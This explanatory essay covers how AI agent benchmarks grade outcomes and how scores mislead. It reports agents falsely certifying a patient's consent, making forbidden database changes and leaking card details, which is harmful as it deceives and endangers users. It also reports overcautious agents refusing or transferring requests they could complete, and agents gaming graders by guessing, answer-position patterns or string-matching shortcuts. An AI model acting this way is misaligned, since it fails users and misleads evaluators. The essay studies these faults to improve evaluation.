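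In BABA-Bench, a program rather than a judging model checks each action when the agent takes it. The program checks whether the agent has permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, and 921 of those runs reached every required outcome. Of these 921, 254 (28%) had broken a rule, most often by acting without a permission they needed. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both score 52.5% when a run must also follow the rules to pass.

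In one case a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Sixteen runs obtained everything required, and all sixteen falsely certified the patient's authorisation on a consent form. In the run that Vasudevan and colleagues print, the agent ticked a box to say that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, though it had never raised the subject. The patient could have confirmed this if asked. Runs that broke a rule took six more steps on average than valid runs by the same model on the same case, so saving effort doesn't explain such failures. When a model lacked a needed permission in one run of a case, it usually lacked one in another, so bad luck doesn't explain them either.

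BABA-Bench uses a language model only to translate the agent's written requests into actions that the program can check. The group did not measure how often the model mistranslated requests in the evaluated runs, so the 28% may include such errors.

### Code that passes its tests but is not usable

A verdict can also leave out whether anyone would accept the finished work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source software projects. An agent passes a task if its code change passes the project's tests. In real projects, a change (called a pull request, or PR) also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the main version.

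METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hired four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes. These came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without knowing who had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which suggests how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

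Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their changes after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. METR also found that merge rates improved more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak. The difference is not statistically significant when the sample includes only models that led the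 field at their release.

### Partial credit

Awarding points for milestones recovers some of the lost information. Suppose the milestones in Rossi's task are finding the account, choosing a keyboard, choosing a thermostat, exchanging the keyboard and exchanging the thermostat. The agent reached four of the five, so it scores 0.8. This helps developers working on hard tasks, because they can see an agent improve from 0.2 to 0.8 while its pass rate is still zero. In BABA-Bench, for instance, 97% of the runs that stopped early had carried out at least one operation.

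The weakness of partial credit is that the score depends on which milestones the benchmark's designers choose. If only the two exchanges count, the same run scores 0.5. If the sole milestone is a single exchange containing both items, as the shop's rules require, it scores 0. None of these choices is wrong, but they could give the same agent very different averages. Partial credit can also reward a half-finished job that leaves the customer worse off. The agent exchanged the keyboard alone, which used up the order's only exchange. An agent that did nothing would have scored lower but left Rossi with more options.

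METR's maintainers also gave a kind of partial credit by rating how close each change was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. On the unadjusted figures, merge rates were 34.9 points below the benchmark scores. Counting a rating of at least 80% as a success shrinks the gap to 23.8 points and raises the success rate of the human-written changes from 68% to about 85%. A threshold of 70% or 90% would have been equally justified and would have produced a different gap.

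### What a success costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares agents by cost as well as accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, one combination of model and harness cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Paying for a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

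For each benchmark, the leaderboard plots a frontier of the agents with the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. A table of pass rates alone would not show this, and it would give developers a reason to buy small gains at any price.

Dividing the cost of a run by the pass rate gives the average cost of a success. In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 have the same pass rate, but Claude Opus 5 costs $5.46 per run and $10.40 per success, while Grok 4.6 costs $2.25 per run and $4.29 per success. GPT-5.6 Luna passes only 36.9% of runs, but each run costs $0.20, so a success costs $0.54.

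Luna comes out ahead in that calculation because it leaves out the cost of failures. Suppose each failed case costs $20 in staff time to discover and repair. Luna fails about 1.7 times for every success, so each success costs about $35. Grok fails 0.9 times for every success, so each success costs about $22. Grok becomes cheaper once a failure costs more than about $5. A buyer therefore needs the pass rate and the running cost as separate figures, to combine with their own estimate of what a failure costs.

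Prices also go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Reporting token counts as well lets readers recalculate the cost at current prices. The two measures can also give different results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks by tokens used but in only one by dollars. A verdict also leaves out how long the run took. In the τ-bench runs by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 took an average of 124 seconds on a shop task and the other two models about 29, which matters if a customer is waiting.

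### Why averages serve harm poorly

Benchmarks for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* makes this comparison after finding agents that booked flights with the wrong card. These scores therefore can't be used to decide whether an agent is safe to deploy.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to put severity into a number. In their reliability study, a language model read the τ-bench transcripts and looked for violations of four kinds: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules. A violation has a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1.0 if high. If a run contains several, only the worst one counts. The safety score is then

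safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average weight in those runs)

An agent that commits a low-severity violation, such as a trivial error in a refund, in 4% of its runs has a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99. A second agent that exposes a customer's personal data in 1% of its runs and behaves perfectly in the rest scores 1 − 0.01 × 1.0, also 0.99. Under these weights, one serious breach counts as much as four trivial ones, which few companies would accept. Raising the top weight to 100 would separate these two agents, but with any finite weight, enough good behaviour can still offset a disaster, and enough small faults can still count as much as one.

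Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their combined score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. They recommend treating it as a hard constraint that an agent must meet whatever its other scores. They also report violations by severity, which is more informative than the single safety score. Newer models committed far fewer violations, high-severity violations were rare, and the most common kind was wrong charges or refunds.

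No formula can make up for having too few runs to catch rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, running each of the 26 audited airline tasks five times has only a 12% chance of catching it. A clean record on a benchmark of this size is therefore weak evidence that the agent won't do something disastrous.

### Outcome grading against reading logs

Most of the evidence above comes from transcripts, also called logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should study them systematically, along with each run's inputs and outputs. The usual reply is that grading outcomes takes less work and is more objective. A program can compare two databases instantly and return the same verdict every time. Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, and a language model that reads them makes errors of its own.

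*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 τ²-bench runs in several ways. Two people labelled a sample of 120 without seeing the automatic verdicts. The benchmark's outcome grader agreed with them 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, while a judging model that read the transcript agreed 58% of the time. The judging model gave the same verdict twice on 98% of runs, so its errors were not random. It was far too lenient, passing 92% of the runs that the outcome grader failed.

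In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent changed the database when the rules required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that was not eligible. The conversations ended politely, and the judge passed all 11. Giving the judge the airline's or shop's policy made no difference. A much stronger model used as the judge passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

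This also matters for the τ-bench results. Cao and colleagues' judge was probably better than Im's, because they used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 mini, supplied the reference solution, which Im's judge lacked, and asked about specific kinds of violation. But most of the errors Im found were missed faults, which Cao and colleagues' hand checks were not designed to detect. If GPT-5 missed some too, the true share of faulty passes is higher than the reported 27% to 78%.

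Im's results are a much stronger argument against trusting a model's overall impression of a transcript than against using logs. The outcome grader marked all 11 forbidden changes as failures, but so did a simple rule that compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the log contained one. The rule needs no model or complete answer key, only a note of whether each type of request calls for a change. It doesn't check whether the change was the right one, and it agreed with the human labels less often than the outcome grader did. Still, a company could run it on live traffic, where there is no reference database.

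Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to have a model search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, searching all 6,390 would cost around £2,100, and probably less, because the 90 were failed runs that had used their full token budget. Customer service conversations are much shorter, and Im paid $5.10 to have the judge with the policy document assess all 2,160 runs. Some of the most useful checks, such as the message counts that led the institute to B4's refusals, don't need a model.

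Outcome graders are also less objective than they look, because a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. METR's maintainers rejected code that the tests had accepted, and tests also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that import a function by a name the task description never mentions, so valid solutions fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that projects write such tests to check one particular change, not every correct solution. Evaluators find faults like these by reading logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports discarding all its results from one τ-bench harness after log reading revealed that the harness had been giving agents examples from the benchmark.

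The sensible arrangement is for programs to check whatever someone can write down precisely, in both the log and the final state, and for judging models to answer narrower questions. People would then check a sample of the runs the models clear as well as the runs they flag. Some rules will be hard to check even this way. None of Im's automatic methods for judging whether an agent had complied with policy did better than always answering "yes", which would have matched the human labels 69% of the time. The two people, reading the same policy, agreed with each other on only 74% of runs, even after meeting to settle their criteria. BABA-Bench contains 134 rules of conduct that call for this sort of judgement, and Vasudevan and colleagues left all of them out of the grade.

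## How agents pass tasks without the skill being tested

An agent without the skill a task is meant to test can sometimes pass it every time, because the success condition doesn't require that skill. Unlike guessing on a yes-or-no test, this takes no luck. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity. They consider a task valid if agents with the tested skill can solve it and agents without the skill can't. They found such failures in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined.

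### Doing nothing

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The ticket is non-refundable, so a competent agent looks up the booking, applies the rule and declines. The correct final database is therefore the same as the starting one.

τ-bench's score for a run is r_action × r_output, where the first term checks the database and the second checks that the agent gave the customer any required facts. If an agent ends the conversation at once, the database stays as it was, so r_action is 1. This task has no required facts, so r_output is 1 as well. The run passes even though the agent never found out what the customer wanted.

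Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 19 of the 50 original airline tasks (38%) and 7 of the 115 shop tasks (6%).

### Listing every answer

Other tasks require the agent to tell the customer something without changing the database. An agent that does nothing fails these tasks, but the grader only checks whether the agent's messages contain the required text (substring matching) and ignores everything else in them. If the required text is "4", an agent that prints the entire database will almost certainly include a 4 somewhere.

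Zhu and colleagues built an agent that does this. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, which is one more airline task and four more shop tasks than the do-nothing agent passed. It gained so little because most tasks also require a change to the database. For instance, in the task about returning a water bottle or exchanging two other items, printing every price in the shop doesn't file the return. GAIA avoids the problem by comparing the agent's whole final answer with the reference, so extra text makes the answer wrong.

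A grader that searches a log for a string can have the same weakness. CVE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents attack websites with known security flaws. One kind of attack makes the site's database pause whenever a guess about its contents is true, so the attacker can infer secrets from the delays. The grader gave credit if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log. An agent could put that word anywhere in a query and pass without causing a pause or learning a secret. Zhu and colleagues found that this check had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, and they replaced it.

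### Giving an empty reply

Some WebArena tasks are impossible, and the right answer to them is "N/A". A language model judges whether the agent's reply means the same thing, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts an empty reply. They put the WebArena score of an agent that does nothing at 4.4%, which matches the share of impossible tasks. On those tasks, this agent beats even the GPT-4 agent that Zhou and colleagues had told to stop when a task seemed impossible.

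Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The causes include empty replies, substring matching for some answers, and plain mistakes by WebArena's judge. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang's summary of the same research, gives an example in which the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey when the correct answer was 63 minutes. An overstatement of as much as 5.2 points could be large relative to agents' scores, since the best agent in WebArena's original results scored only 14.41%.

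### Why repeated runs don't help

Running each task several times exposes an agent that succeeds by luck, because its pass^k falls as k grows. But a do-nothing agent behaves identically on every run, so it passes the same 19 airline tasks each time, and its pass^k and pass@k are both 38% for every k.

Requiring agents to pass the same task on repeated runs therefore improves the do-nothing agent's position relative to real agents. Agent B, which has a 60% chance of passing any task on any run, is well ahead of the do-nothing agent on a single run, but it falls behind on pass^2, where it must pass both of two runs and scores 36%. The do-nothing agent also gets a perfect 1.0 for outcome consistency, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

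While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran their agent repeatedly and looked for tasks it almost never passed, so they missed the tasks that an idle agent would pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious successes too. In CVE-Bench, they noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack, in which they had to make a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

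### Agents that score below the baseline

The 38% is a no-skill baseline, and real agents have scored below it. Zhu and colleagues compare it with a GPT-4o agent that passed 35% of the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 2025 airline scores of 20% for o3 (10 of 50 tasks) and 30% for GPT-5 (15 of 50).

An agent that acts can score lower than one that does nothing. The do-nothing agent gets every point on the 19 tasks where the database should stay the same, so a real agent loses points if it makes a change on any of them. It can make up for those losses only on the other 31 tasks, where the do-nothing agent gets no points.

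Suppose an agent wrongly changes a booking in 9 of the 19 tasks and correctly completes 5 of the 31. It passes 10 + 5 = 15 tasks, or 30%. It can do five jobs that the do-nothing agent can't, yet it scores eight points lower. A second agent could also reach 30% by passing 4 of the 19 and 11 of the 31. This agent is more capable but also more dangerous, because it gives most customers what they ask for whether or not the rules allow it. The total doesn't distinguish the two agents. Both splits are hypothetical and don't describe GPT-5's actual record.

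Wrongly granting a request is a realistic way to lose these points, as the forbidden changes in Im's τ²-bench runs show.

The low scores in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* may also have other causes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran most evaluations only once because of the cost. The do-nothing agent always passes 19 of these tasks, so only the real agent's score varies by chance. Chance typically moves a score like GPT-5's by up to about three tasks, so it could explain GPT-5's shortfall of four, but o3's shortfall of nine is much harder to explain that way. The airline results also come from a general-purpose harness, which did worse than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons on two other benchmarks. Flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures, since 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems.

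The do-nothing baseline is still useful because many real agents are overcautious and earn points the same way. A model that refused every request, or handed every customer to a human, would score 38% on these tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes an agent that transferred a customer although it had enough information to complete the booking. Such a transfer fails a booking task but passes any task where the right answer is to refuse. If the pass rate rises after a prompt change, the developer needs to know which group of tasks the gain came from.

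### What the checklist asks for

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Four items cover the routes described above. The table shows the team's verdicts on the two benchmarks.

| Requirement | τ-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Substring matching can't be beaten by listing all possible answers | Not met | Not met |
| The required text is too complex to guess | Not met | Not met |
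| The required end state is too complex to reach by a trivial change | Not met | Met |
| The benchmark reports the scores of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing | Not met | Not met |

Another item is that designers should minimise the chance of passing by random guessing in tasks that take several steps of reasoning and end in a single answer. GAIA and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, both meet this requirement.

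The item about trivial agents is probably the most useful of these. The others depend on a designer foreseeing how an unskilled agent might pass, while running such an agent finds the affected tasks directly. This also takes very little compute, since a do-nothing agent makes no model calls of its own. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA met this requirement, by reporting how well a search engine did on its questions.

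### Later benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* credits τ²-bench with addressing several known issues in τ-bench's task specifications and metrics. But an agent that does nothing may still pass a corrected task. For example, if an audit resolves a contradiction in the refund policy but the right outcome is still to refuse the refund, the correct final database is the same as the starting one.

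Removing faulty tasks can raise the baseline set by a do-nothing agent. That agent passes 19 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, or 38%. An audit left 26 of the 50, so the baseline is now somewhere between zero, if the audit removed all 19, and 73%, if it kept them all. Changing the grader can also change the baseline. In the March 2026 release of τ²-bench, most shop tasks have only a database check, and a do-nothing agent passes any of those in which the database should stay the same. Evaluators therefore need to run the do-nothing agent again after every revision.

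*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests a do-nothing agent on a benchmark of errands across simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. The do-nothing agent sends one fixed, uninformative reply and calls no tools, and it passed 0 of 397 tasks. The best real agent, GPT-6 Astra in a harness called OpenHands, passed 70.0%, so none of that score comes from tasks that the do-nothing agent would pass.

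An idle agent scores zero on MultiVerse largely because of the choice of tasks. In 389 of the 396 tasks used in the main experiments, the reference solution changes something in the simulated services, so an agent that does nothing leaves the wrong end state. When the user only wants information, a judging model compares the agent's final message with a reference answer, and an uninformative reply fails. But at most seven tasks can have "change nothing" as the right end state, so MultiVerse provides far less evidence than τ-bench about whether agents leave things alone when they should.

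Yang and colleagues also applied the checklist to MultiVerse and five similar benchmarks. Only MultiVerse reported a trivial agent's score. Three of the others, including AutomationBench, failed the item on listing answers. AutomationBench grades only the end state, but that can include text such as the body of an email, which an agent can fill with possible answers as easily as a chat message. MultiVerse met 28 of the 33 items that applied to it, the most of the six, though its own developers did the marking.

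Even if one unskilled policy scores zero, another could still pass some tasks. Some MultiVerse tasks require the agent to ask the user for missing information. In one, a bakery has to record a customer's extra bread rolls and croissants, and only the user knows how many. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in one run by asking the user and learning that the quantities were 6 and 24. In a run with another harness, it recorded one of each without asking and failed. If the customer had happened to want one of each, the grader would have accepted the quantities in the second run.

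Accidents of this sort were rare. Of 18,000 attempts at one group of such tasks, 248 passed without a reply from the user. In 169 of these, the agent picked from options it could see in the apps, and its habitual choice matched what the user was supposed to want. On a task about choosing a playlist, all 45 passing attempts picked the same title. Yang and colleagues point out that all 169 would have failed if the task's writer had chosen the other option. Because these agents were not picking at random, repeating the runs would again make the successes look dependable.

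### Giving credit for a correct refusal

The best defence of tasks that a do-nothing agent can pass is that recognising an impossible task is itself a skill. Airlines don't want agents to refund non-refundable tickets, and Yao and colleagues deliberately included requests for such refunds. Without these requests, a benchmark would reward agents for doing whatever customers ask.

That is a good reason to keep these tasks, but it doesn't justify passing a run merely because nothing changed. An unchanged database shows that the agent avoided one mistake. To credit the agent with recognising the problem, a grader also has to check that the agent looked up the facts that rule out the request, which in the refund task means reading the booking. The grader must also check that the agent told the customer it was refusing and gave the correct reason. The do-nothing agent fails both checks.

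An agent that opens every booking and then tells every customer that the ticket is non-refundable would still pass. Evaluators can catch this by pairing each impossible task with a possible one that looks the same at first, such as an identical request from a customer with a refundable ticket. If an agent earns credit only when it refuses the first and completes the second, agents that always refuse and agents that always comply both score zero.

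In WebArena, telling the GPT-4 agent to stop when a task seemed impossible raised its success on impossible tasks. But the agent also gave up on many feasible ones, so much of the gain probably came from quitting more readily.

These checks can also go wrong. A rule that requires a particular lookup may fail an agent that found the same fact another way, so the rule should accept any tool call that returns the fact. Judging the agent's stated reason usually requires a language model, and such judges tend to be lenient. Human reviewers of 100 of MultiVerse's verdicts on final messages considered 38 of the messages wrong, and the judge had passed 6 of those. This was partly because the judge is given only the final message and not the log, so it can't check whether the agent had evidence for what it wrote. A program can search the log for the lookup, so the judge only has to decide whether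 the explanation matches what the agent found.

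## How a small set of possible answers raises scores

Unlike an agent that does nothing, an agent that guesses needs luck to pass a task. But guessing predictably raises scores on benchmarks with many questions that each have only a few possible answers.

Suppose an agent truly solves a share κ (kappa) of the questions and guesses on the rest. With m equally likely answers to each question, its expected score is

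κ + (1 − κ)/m

With κ = 0.3 and 100 yes-or-no questions, the agent solves 30 and guesses on the other 70. It gets about 35 of those guesses right, so it scores about 65%. The table compares this agent with one that solves half the questions.

| Possible answers (m) | Score if κ = 0.3 | Score if κ = 0.5 | Gap in points | Guesses as a share of the weaker agent's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
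| 2 | 65% | 75% | 10 | 54% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 62.5% | 15 | 37% |
| 10 | 37% | 55% | 18 | 19% |
| Too many to guess | 30% | 50% | 20 | 0% |

The weaker agent gains more because it guesses on more questions. With m possible answers, any difference in κ is multiplied by 1 − 1/m, so a 20-point difference in skill becomes a 10-point difference in scores when there are two possible answers.

Guessing also adds noise: the weaker agent's 70 guesses typically move its yes-or-no score about four points up or down, even if the questions and its skill stay the same. Because the gap between the two agents is smaller on yes-or-no questions, telling them apart takes about 3.6 times as many of these as questions that nobody could guess, according to the standard-error formula for independent results.

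Guessing adds few points when an agent can already solve nearly every question. An agent that solves 95% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest scores 96.25% on average. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.49% with four options, and adjusting for guesses lowers that only to 99.32%. With 100 options, where a blind guess succeeds 1% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 98.98%.

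Guessing hides the same proportion of failures at every level of skill. On yes-or-no questions it hides half of them, so an agent that truly fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.5% of the time. This matters if a company wants to know how many mistakes to expect from an agent that scores 99%.

### What retries do to a guesser

If one correct answer in k attempts is enough, as in pass@k, a guesser succeeds with probability

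1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

Five independent guesses include the right answer to a yes-or-no question 96.9% of the time, and to a four-option question 76.3% of the time.

| Possible answers (m) | One guess | Two guesses | Five guesses | Score with five attempts if κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 43.8% | 76.3% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 41.0% | 58.7% |

An agent that never repeats a guess does even better. It is certain to find the right answer to a yes-or-no question by its second attempt and to a four-option question by its fourth.

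Good tests can show which of several attempts at a coding task succeeded, but a yes-or-no question usually has no such check. A user who receives three answers of "yes" and two of "no" has been given the right answer but can't tell which it is.

### Why 1/m can be too low

The formula assumes that the possible answers are equally likely and that the agent has no clue which is right. Often neither is true.

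#### Some answers are more common than others

If the right answer is "no" for 70% of the questions in a benchmark, always answering "no" scores 70%. An agent that solves 30% of the questions and answers "no" to the rest would score about 79%, assuming the unsolved questions have the same mix of answers. If it guessed "yes" or "no" at random on the unsolved questions, it would score about 65%.

Even questions without listed options can have a small set of likely answers. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Keep Guessing?* with MATH, a collection of difficult math problems. Earlier research had found that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of the problems in one attempt but 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. One interpretation was that small models have hidden ability that enough attempts would bring out.

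Yona and colleagues tested another explanation. They counted the answers in the benchmark's training set and built a baseline that tried the most common answer first, then the next most common, without looking at the problem. On 128 test problems, they compared this baseline with repeated attempts by real models:

| Method, with 1,000 answers per problem | Problems with at least one correct answer |
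|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B answers every time | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B answers 10 times, then common answers fill the other 990 attempts | 91% |
| Common answers only | 73% |

So 990 further attempts by a capable model achieved only six points more than 990 blind guesses. All the Pythia models did worse than the baseline. The group also inspected ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model got the correct answer of 5 miles by multiplying and subtracting irrelevant numbers. On a set of factual questions, guessing the most common answers to each type of question eventually beat the models tested.

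The comparison favours the baseline in one respect, because the baseline tries 1,000 different answers while a model often repeats its own. A model that scores below the baseline may therefore still be better at mathematics. The study is also from 2024, so its models are now old. The result is mainly a warning about the benchmark, since any method that gets 1,000 tries at each MATH problem can pass most of them without doing mathematics.

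In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They found that models favor some answer letters over others regardless of the question, and that this affects their scores in much the same way as a student's rule of "guess A if uncertain". Suppose A is right for 30% of the questions and D for 20%. Two agents that each know half the answers would score 65% if they guess A on the rest and 60% if they guess D.

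More recent models can pick up such patterns from the prompt itself. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and chose the "right" answers at random, so scores should be near 25%. But all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95%. The prompt began with five solved examples, and in most test conditions the right answer was in the same position in the examples as in the questions. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were following the examples.

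These scores show that a model can find and use a pattern unrelated to the subject of the test. They don't measure how much models gain in practice, because a real benchmark would rarely have such an obvious pattern. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and required the full text of the answer, several models' scores fell to around 25%.

#### Agents can rule options out

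An agent that can dismiss two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing right. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain this way. They pooled all 20 options from five questions about the same passage in QuALITY, a reading test, and had the model match each question with its answer. Most wrong options now looked plausible for at least one question in the group, so they were harder to rule out.

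Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, and the gap between the two grew from 25 points to 46. gpt-oss-120b, which had been 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B, ended up behind it.

Qwen's score fell further than blind guessing can explain. If Qwen had known 60.5% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored 70.4% with four options and about 62% with 20. Its actual score with 20 options was about 16 points lower. Eltahir and colleagues attribute the whole loss to credit that the original format gave for eliminating wrong options. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, they instead filled the list with correct answers to unrelated questions, and every text model scored at least as well as it had with four options.

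Listed options can also lead a model to the correct answer after a wrong calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models choosing from four options with models computing the answer to the same problems in code. When a model's code gave a badly wrong value, the same model often also reached that value in the multiple-choice version, then picked the nearest option. Some models noted that their result was not on the list. For example, if the correct answer is 35 and the options are 4, 35, 400 and 9,000, a model that calculates 60 will pick 35, and the grader will count the failed calculation as a success.

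#### The question or its surroundings can reveal the answer

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that never sees the question might pick the soda because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and pick the can for the right reason.

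The group counts a correct answer as a shortcut only if the model did not correctly infer the missing question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% remained after the group removed cases where the models had correctly inferred the question. High scores without the question are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone checks how the models got them.

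Agents can also guess the answers to some tasks. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to search transcripts for signs of guessing and had people check a sample of the results. They found several cases in CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its graders require an exact match, but many answers are colours, axis names or plot labels, which have few plausible values. Some agents reported a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, as "<0.05" without finishing the analysis, which is a good guess because so many published papers report it.

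In a task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, the agent has to write a program that outputs a digit from 0 to 9. A program that always prints the same digit has a 10% chance of passing. In one transcript, the agent wrote such a program but chose the wrong digit.

### A random guesser that looks like the best buy

Guessing can also distort measures built on the pass rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the average cost of a correct answer. If a model never solves a question, the paper uses the cost of hiring a human expert instead.

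A test of this measure included a small model instructed to pick an option at random. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a correct answer cost $0.00021 with the random guesser and $8.07 with the best real model, OpenAI's o1. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it cost $0.000079 with the guesser and $0.0062 with the best real model.

The guesser wins on GPQA-Diamond partly because it has some chance of getting each question right, so the calculation never includes an expert's fee. The real models are much more accurate, but they never get some questions right, and those incur the fee. The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer for free, but anyone who could do that for a science question would have little need for the model.

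Erol and colleagues suggest excluding random guessers, shuffling the options and requiring consistent answers, using pass^k, or charging for failed attempts. Pass^k is less effective here than it sounds because the guesser costs so little to run. If a pass required five correct answers in a row, a four-option guesser would need 1,024 batches of five on average, at a total cost of only about $0.27. Its cost would not exceed $8.07 until a pass required eight in a row, and that rule would raise the real models' costs too. Charging for failures addresses the problem more directly, since the guesser gives three wrong answers for every right one.

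### Answering without looking

Suppose an agent has to explore a simulated house and report whether any window is open. It inspects the house properly in 30 of 100 runs and guesses in the other 70. If half the houses have an open window, it scores 65%, and 35 of its 65 correct answers are guesses. If only one house in ten has an open window, an agent that always answers "no" without exploring scores 90%.

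The two answers also require different amounts of work, since an agent can justify "yes" after finding one open window but must check every window to justify "no". A grader that receives only the word "no" can't distinguish an agent that checked the whole house from one that stopped after the first room. The same applies to an agent searching a company's code for exposed passwords, where a false "no" could leave them exposed.

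*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with an agent that had to navigate to a target and answer questions about what it saw. The agent didn't reach the target in any of 200 episodes, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored within 0.1 points of that when it received no images. Its score therefore came from the wording of the questions, the room labels and the answer choices.

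When Garg and colleagues gave the model the views from a correct route, its score rose by about 12 points to 57.4%, which shows that the agent had failed to collect available evidence. Because the rise was so small, even the higher score mostly reflects what the model could answer without looking. Four of the eight question types were largely answerable from text.

A developer can check whether guessing raises scores by running the model with no access to the environment. *Beyond the Destination* (Garg and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for agents that explore their surroundings, includes such "blind" models among its baselines. If the blind score is 45%, an agent's score of 46% gives almost no information about its ability to explore.

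Agents that work with software can skip the exploration too. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three scripts in order and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 found the two labels in the plotting script's code and never ran the scripts. Even if it had guessed which label belonged to which line, it would have had a 50% chance of being right. Mohl and colleagues rated this a serious flaw. It is a flaw because the benchmark is supposed to test whether the agent can reproduce the results, though reading the code would have been a sensible way to save time for a user who only wanted the labels.

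### Adding more options

The simplest remedy is to increase m. Going from four options to ten lowers the score of an agent with κ = 0.3 from 47.5% to 37%. But someone has to write the extra options, which must be wrong but plausible.

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has up to ten options per question, and language models wrote many of the new ones. Balepur and colleagues found that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is "zero", but a language model added "does not change" as a wrong option. An agent that knows the answer still has to guess which of the two is marked correct. The models that judged the questions make mistakes, but the same models judged both benchmarks.

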